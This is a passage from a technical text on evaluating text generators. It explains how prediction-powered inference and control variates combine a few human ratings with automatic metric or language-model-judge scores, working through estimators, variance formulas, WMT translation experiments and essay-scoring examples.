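These problems could lead someone to stop treating human ratings as the standard for metrics. People disagree with each other and with themselves. When two of the teachers rescored the stories they had disagreed on most, one of them gave a different score than before in about 20% of cases. A metric gives the same text the same score each time. Freitag and colleagues also found that nearly all the automatic metrics from WMT 2020 agreed better with the professionals' MQM ranking than WMT's own human ratings did.

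Much of the disagreement between raters is noise that averages out over many segments. Freitag and colleagues' two panels of professionals used different methods and shared no members. Their scores on single segments correlated at only about 0.5 (Kendall's $\tau$). When scores were averaged over the test set, the two panels ranked all ten Chinese-to-English entries in the same order, apart from one tie, and their English-to-German rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Agreement on single segments therefore greatly understated how reliable these raters were.

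Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the error that comes from using the wrong raters or asking the wrong question, because that error is a bias, like a metric's. Thousands more crowd workers would probably still have scored VolcTrans level with a professional translator, and correcting that result takes different raters. A thousand more readers would still have given the poet's impossible career a middling score for logic unless they were asked a different question. Before paying for more ratings, a team can run a small second study with different raters or a different protocol. If the two results differ by more than their standard errors can explain, a larger sample won't resolve the disagreement.

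The metrics did better than crowd workers, but that doesn't mean they can replace human evaluation as the standard, because both were judged against ratings by professional translators. Without those ratings, nobody could have known that the metrics were more accurate than the crowd.

The right panel of raters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Translators and ordinary readers can disagree about a free translation without either group being wrong, because translators check it against the source and ordinary readers only read the translation. $\delta$ is therefore a different quantity for each group, and a team has to decide whose judgment its claim is about before it recruits anyone. A leaflet on medicines probably needs two separate studies, one in which a pharmacist checks the facts and one in which patients judge the clarity.

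## Combining human ratings with metric scores

A human evaluation with the right raters and the right question has no bias, but it often has too few ratings to separate two good systems. A metric can score thousands of texts, but scoring more of them doesn't reduce its bias. Prediction-powered evaluation combines the two. It scores every output of both systems with the metric, has people rate a random subset, and uses their ratings to estimate the metric's bias.

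Suppose two summarisers, A and B, each summarise 1,000 articles, and people rate both summaries for 100 of them. (The numbers are invented, and the metric uses the raters' scale.) On the other 900 articles, the metric scores B higher by 0.05 on average. On the 100 rated articles, it scores B higher by 0.03, but people score A higher by 0.10, so the metric overstates B's advantage by 0.13. Subtracting 0.13 from B's lead on the other 900 articles puts A ahead by 0.08.

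### Control variates

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, brought this idea to text generation from simulation, where statisticians use control variates to reduce the noise in an estimate. A control variate is a second quantity that varies along with the one they want to estimate and whose average they already know. A metric score can serve as a control variate because a program can compute its average over every output.

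Chaganty and colleagues estimated the average rating of a single system. Let $y_i$ be a person's rating of the $i$-th of $n$ randomly chosen outputs. Let $g_i$ be the metric's score for it, rescaled so that the scores of all the system's outputs average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \alpha g_i\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the covariance between the metric score and the human rating. If the raters happen to get an easy batch, the metric will tend to score it above 0, and the subtraction lowers the estimate. Over many batches the subtracted term averages 0, so a biased metric can't push the estimate in either direction. The variance is

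$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_f^2(1-\rho^2) + \sigma_a^2\right).$$

Here $\sigma_f$ measures how much quality varies between outputs, $\sigma_a$ how much single ratings scatter around an output's true quality, and $\rho$ how well the metric correlates with true quality. A good metric shrinks the $\sigma_f$ term but doesn't reduce the raters' noise. The paper proves that no other unbiased estimate from the same ratings and scores has a lower worst-case variance. Larger savings therefore require better metrics or less noisy ratings.

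In a 2018 study, Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 crowd judgments of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and of answers to questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of questions with web passages. Adding metric scores cut the number of ratings needed by only 7% to 13%.

The metrics were part of the problem. On one question-answering system, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.31 with human judgments. Across all the systems, 56% of distinct answers were correct but had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5. Some reference answers were also wrong. One gave "37 to 41 weeks" as the age at which a mother can feel a fetus move, and two systems that gave the same wrong answer got a perfect score.

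The raters' noise was the other cause. When people rated the overall quality of summaries, the variance from this noise, $\sigma_a^2$, was as large as the variance in quality, $\sigma_f^2$, so even a perfect metric could at most have halved the number of ratings. Asking workers to correct a summary instead of scoring it reduced $\sigma_a^2/\sigma_f^2$ from 1.00 to 0.36, but a correction cost about $0.40 and a score about $0.15. With a metric that correlates at 0.3, corrections would need about a third fewer judgments than scores for the same precision relative to the spread in quality, which is not enough to make up for the higher price.

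### The estimator for two systems

In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues published prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. Gao and colleagues adapted it to estimate the difference $\delta$ between two systems.

For each test item $j$, let $d_j$ be the human rating of A's output minus the human rating of B's, and let $f_j$ be the same difference in metric scores. People rate $L$ items and leave $U$ unrated. The paired estimator is

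$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unrated}} f_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{rated}}\left(d_j - \lambda f_j\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight that sets how much the metric counts. Rearranging the terms makes it easier to see what the metric contributes:

$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right).$$

The estimate is the average human difference $\bar{d}$, adjusted if the rated items were unusually favourable to one system. In the example above, A's metric lead was −0.03 on the rated articles and −0.05 on the others. The rated articles therefore slightly favoured A, and with $\lambda = 1$ the human lead of 0.10 drops to 0.08.

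This form also shows why a bad metric does not bias the estimate. Let $\varphi$ be the metric's average lead for A over all possible inputs, however wrong that lead is. Because people rate a random subset, both $\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}}$ and $\bar{f}_{\text{rated}}$ have the expected value $\varphi$, so the bracket has the expected value 0. The estimate therefore has the same expected value as $\bar{d}$, which is $\delta$. This is true for any fixed $\lambda$, and the metric needn't use the same scale as the raters. It is also true if developers tuned a system to the metric, since the bias from tuning is in both averages and cancels.

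### The best weight

A bad metric can still add noise, and $\lambda$ controls how much. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{L} - \frac{2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(d,f)}{L} + \lambda^2\left(\frac{1}{L}+\frac{1}{U}\right)\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

The middle term is the gain from a metric that varies along with the ratings, and the last is the noise that the metric brings in. The sum is smallest at

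$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(d,f)}{\left(1+\frac{L}{U}\right)\operatorname{Var}(f)},$$

and at that value it equals

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{L}\left(1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\,r^2\right),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the human differences and the metric differences. The factor outside the bracket is the variance of a purely human evaluation, so with the best weight the combination is never worse than the ratings alone. If $r$ is 0, the best weight is 0 and the formula ignores the metric. If $r$ is negative, the weight is negative too, so a metric that reliably prefers the worse output is as useful as one that reliably prefers the better one.

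Researchers don't know $\lambda^{*}$ in advance, so they estimate it from the rated items. This reintroduces a small bias, but Chaganty and colleagues showed that in their version the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the noise, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### What 100 ratings are worth

Suppose that 100 items have human ratings and 900 do not, and that the human and metric differences both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.6. The best weight for the metric is $0.6/(1+1/9) = 0.54$. This reduces the variance to $1 - 0.9 \times 0.36 = 0.676$ of its value with human ratings alone, so the combined estimate is as precise as one from $100/0.676$, or about 148, human ratings. At a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent number is about 109. The table gives this number for other cases.

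| Correlation of the differences | 100 unrated items | 900 unrated items | Unlimited unrated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 122 | 148 | 156 |
| 0.9 | 168 | 369 | 526 |

Scoring more texts with a weak metric soon stops helping. Improving the metric helps far more than enlarging the test set, but only a very good metric makes 100 human ratings as informative as several hundred.

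The gain at 0.6 is useful but modest. If A's true lead is 0.2 standard deviations, a test on 100 human ratings alone detects it about 52% of the time, while the combined test detects it about 68%.

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 without checking can give a less precise estimate than not using the metric. At a correlation of 0.3, the variance would rise to 1.51 times that of the ratings alone, so the estimate from the 100 ratings would be only as precise as one from 66 ratings without the metric.

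### A test on six translation datasets

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets, covering three language pairs from 2022, two from 2023 and one from 2024. Each dataset had between 1,098 and 1,955 source texts, translations by 11 to 17 systems, and human ratings of every translation. They treated each dataset as the whole population, so they knew the true difference between any two systems. For each pair of systems and each sample size, they drew 20 to 200 items with ratings and 800 more with the ratings hidden, computed the estimates, and repeated this 1,000 times.

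The 95% confidence intervals computed only from the scores of GEMBA, a language-model judge, were very narrow and contained the true difference in only about 30% of trials, so a paper that reported them would usually have given a precise but wrong estimate of the difference. Combining the same scores with human ratings gave intervals that contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from the ratings alone.

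Another comparison, using the trained metric MetricX, measured how often each test detected a real difference. The metric-only test used all the items, 880 in one setting, while the human-only test used only the 80 that people had rated. For some pairs of systems, the metric-only test still detected the difference less often than the human-only test. Bias in the metric can explain this, since the larger sample should have made detection more likely. The combined test detected differences more often than the human-only test throughout.

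### How much each metric saves

With many unrated items, a metric reduces the number of ratings needed to compare two systems by a fraction of about $r^2$. Gao and colleagues average this fraction over all pairs of systems and call it the prediction-powered saving ratio. A ratio of 0.1 means people have to rate about 10% fewer items for the same precision. These are the savings for some of the 25 to 35 metrics in each dataset.

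| Translation data | Best metric | COMET | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 15.5% (MetricX) | 14.0% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| English to Russian, 2022 | 13.5% (MetricX) | 10.2% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | 9.3% (COMET) | 9.3% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 18.6% (COMETKiwi) | 14.9% | 11.3% | 0.3% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | 10.1% (COMETKiwi-XXL) | 9.6% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
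| Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 | 12.4% (MetricX) | 11.2% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

Even the best metrics reduce the number of human ratings needed by less than a fifth, and BERTScore typically reduces it by a few percent. These metrics date from 2024 or earlier. A current language model may save more ratings, although the versions of GEMBA in these datasets, which also use language models, saved only 6% to 9%.

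A high system-level correlation doesn't predict a large saving in human ratings. In the Japanese data, XLsim had the highest system-level Pearson correlation of all 35 metrics, 0.987, but saved 5.6% of the ratings. A metric can get a high correlation by separating good systems from bad ones, but to save ratings it has to track how the gap between two particular systems changes from one text to the next.

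Predicting the difference between two outputs' human scores is harder than predicting the score of one output. Across the six datasets, the average metric's correlation with the human score was between 0.27 and 0.43 for a single output, but only between 0.17 and 0.25 for the difference. The gap was smallest for English to Chinese, at 0.29 against 0.24. Estimates of savings based on a published segment-level correlation will therefore usually be too optimistic.

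To check that the ratio reflects how many fewer ratings are needed with a metric, the researchers counted the ratings each test required for 80% power, with and without each metric. The reduction and the ratio correlated at between 0.86 and 0.99 across metrics. The ratio also distinguished metrics better than the usual system-level measures. On the English-to-German data, 412 of the 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly by the ratio, compared with 306 by soft pairwise accuracy.

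### Rating the same inputs

People can rate A's and B's outputs for the same inputs, or rate A on one random set and B on another. Both designs give an unbiased estimate, but the paired one is usually much more precise, because a hard source text tends to lower both systems' ratings and the difference cancels that effect. For human-only evaluation the extra variance of the unpaired design is exactly

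$$\frac{2}{L}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_A, Y_B),$$

where $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are the ratings of the two systems on the same input.

On the six datasets, unpaired ratings raised the variance by 16% to 181% on average. The increase was largest for English to Russian, where an unpaired study would have needed about 2.8 times as many ratings as a paired one, while the best metric saved 13.5%. Pairing often matters more than the choice of metric, and it adds no expense if both systems can run on the same inputs. Adding metric scores narrowed the gap, because metrics track single scores better than differences between two systems' scores, but the unpaired design was still worse in at least 92% of cases.

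### False positives with few ratings

The variance formula depends on the covariance between human and metric differences, which a few ratings estimate poorly. If the metric happens to agree with the raters on those few items, the formula overstates how much noise the metric removes.

Gao and colleagues simulated pairs of equally good systems with 20 rated and 800 unrated items. A test at the 5% level should produce a false winner in 5% of trials. The standard test, which assumes the estimate follows a bell curve, did so in 7.2% of trials when the differences correlated at 0.3 and in 10.4% when they correlated at 0.7. With more extreme ratings, the 10.4% rose to 12.3%. The excess disappeared when the researchers used the true variances and covariance, so most of it came from estimating them from only 20 items.

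Their alternative is a permutation test:

1. Subtract the average metric difference from every $f_j$, so that the metric's overall bias doesn't affect the test.
2. For each item, flip a coin. On tails, reverse the signs of both $d_j$ and $f_j$, as if A and B had swapped outputs.
3. Compute $\lambda$ and the estimate again from the altered data.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one.

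If that happens rarely, the real lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The test kept false positives at about 5% in every setting, but it detects real differences a little less often than the standard test. It also assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

### Planning a study and the limit for judges

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give formulas and software for calculating how many human ratings a combined study needs. Their rule of thumb is that a metric reduces this number by about $r^2 \times 100\%$, where $r$ is its correlation with the ratings. Detecting a standardised difference of 0.2 with 80% power takes 196 ratings without a metric. If there are many unrated items, it takes about 178 with a metric that correlates at 0.3 and about 125 with one that correlates at 0.6. A team can estimate $r$ from an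 earlier study on similar texts, but if the estimate is too high, the new study will have too few ratings.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) conclude that a language-model judge no better than the systems it grades "won't beat twice the data", meaning that it can at most double the effective number of human labels. By the formula above, even doubling requires a correlation of about 0.71 with the human differences, well above what the metrics in the WMT data reached.

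Averaging more judges can raise the correlation, but the gain is limited because judges share errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that a large panel can amount to only a few independent votes. It also cites a result that, for judgments of which of two systems is better, a large enough budget is better spent on new items than on second ratings of the same ones. The 2018 variance formula supports the same choice for rating scales. With a fixed number of ratings, rating each item twice halves the raters' noise on it but also halves the number of items, so variation between items contributes twice as much to the variance of the estimate.

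The same correction works when people pick the better of two texts instead of scoring them. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) develops a version that is compatible with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. This version can also use a judge's probabilities for each verdict instead of a single verdict. Suppose a judge prefers A on 65% of the unrated questions and 60% of the rated ones, and people prefer A on 52% of the rated ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimated share of questions on which people prefer A is $52 + 0.5 \times (65 - 60) = 54.5\%$.

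Other researchers adjust the weight as ratings come in. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes a method for deciding whether a model meets a required standard. The method relies more on the automatic evaluator if the evaluator proves accurate and goes back to human data if it doesn't.

### Tests outside translation

Gao and colleagues expect their method to work for other kinds of text but tested it only on translation. The 2018 savings on summaries and answers are direct evidence for more open-ended text, but they come from old metrics and apply to estimating one system's average score. Savings could be even smaller when comparing two summarisers, because metrics usually track differences between scores less well than single scores.

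Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested current judges on 860 essays by English learners on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics ($p = 0.47$). Six language models then scored the essays, and their average agreed well with the raters' scores (weighted $\kappa$ = 0.66). Yet the models' scores alone differed significantly between topics ($p = 0.0002$), and three of the six pairs of topics appeared to differ. The models had overrated one topic and underrated another.

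With 30 human-rated essays per topic, the corrected test gave $p = 0.31$. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random selections of essays, and 3.7% of the selections produced a false finding, the same share as with the human ratings alone. With the correction, the 30 ratings were about as informative as 47 ratings without it. The essays were written by students, not text generators. Because the topics hardly differed, the example shows that the correction protects against a false finding but can't show whether it helps detect a real one.

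A second example uses simulated data in which one version really is better. A chatbot gives feedback on practice job interviews, and its developer wants to know whether a plainer writing style is better. The plainer style is better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge favors long answers and scores it 0.08 points lower. With 15 human ratings per version, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Agreement between the judge and the human ratings was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which would have reassured most developers even though the judge scored the better version lower.

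In Arawjo's other simulations, uncorrected scores often produced the most false positives when judges had high agreement. On rating scales, false positives peaked when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge's bias is more likely to look statistically significant when its random error is small. Corrected tests kept the false positive rate near 5% whatever the agreement.

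Arawjo recommends the combination only if $r^2$ is at least 0.4, and considers a judge too poor to use below 0.2. By that standard, none of the metrics in the WMT data would be worth using on average, since the best reached 0.186. Whether a small saving is worthwhile depends partly on how much work it takes. Saving 10% of the ratings is a gain if a team has already computed the metric scores, but it may not justify building and testing a judge.

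### What the method needs

The articles that people rate must be a random sample. Suppose that A is better by 0.10 on both short and long articles, and that the metric is right about short articles but scores B higher by 0.10 on long ones. If people rate only short articles, the metric appears to make no mistakes. With half the unrated articles long and $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $0.10 + (0.00 - 0.10) = 0$, so the two systems appear equal. The human ratings alone would have given the correct difference of 0.10. Choosing texts because they are quick to read, or because the metric's scores look suspicious, causes the same problem.

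The paired estimator also requires people to rate both systems' outputs for each chosen item. If they rate system A on news articles and system B on legal contracts, the comparison mixes the difference between systems with the difference between texts, and metric scores won't separate the two.

The rated items must also not be used to build the metric. If a developer reads the disagreements between judge and raters and then rewrites the judge's prompt, the judge will do unusually well on those items, and the correction will underestimate its errors on the rest. Arawjo advises setting aside a separate set of ratings for tuning before looking at any ratings.

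The correction needs enough human ratings to be usable. Arawjo advises at least 30 per system and reports no results below 15. These minimums won't be enough to detect a small difference. With fewer than about 100 ratings, the permutation test is safer when the metric agrees closely with people.

The correction removes only the metric's errors relative to the human ratings. If crowd workers score a fluent mistranslation as highly as an accurate translation, the combined estimate will contain the same error, with a narrower confidence interval around the wrong value.

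The ratings correct the metric's bias only for the pair of systems that people rated. That bias differs from pair to pair, so a team that releases a new version has to collect new ratings for it.
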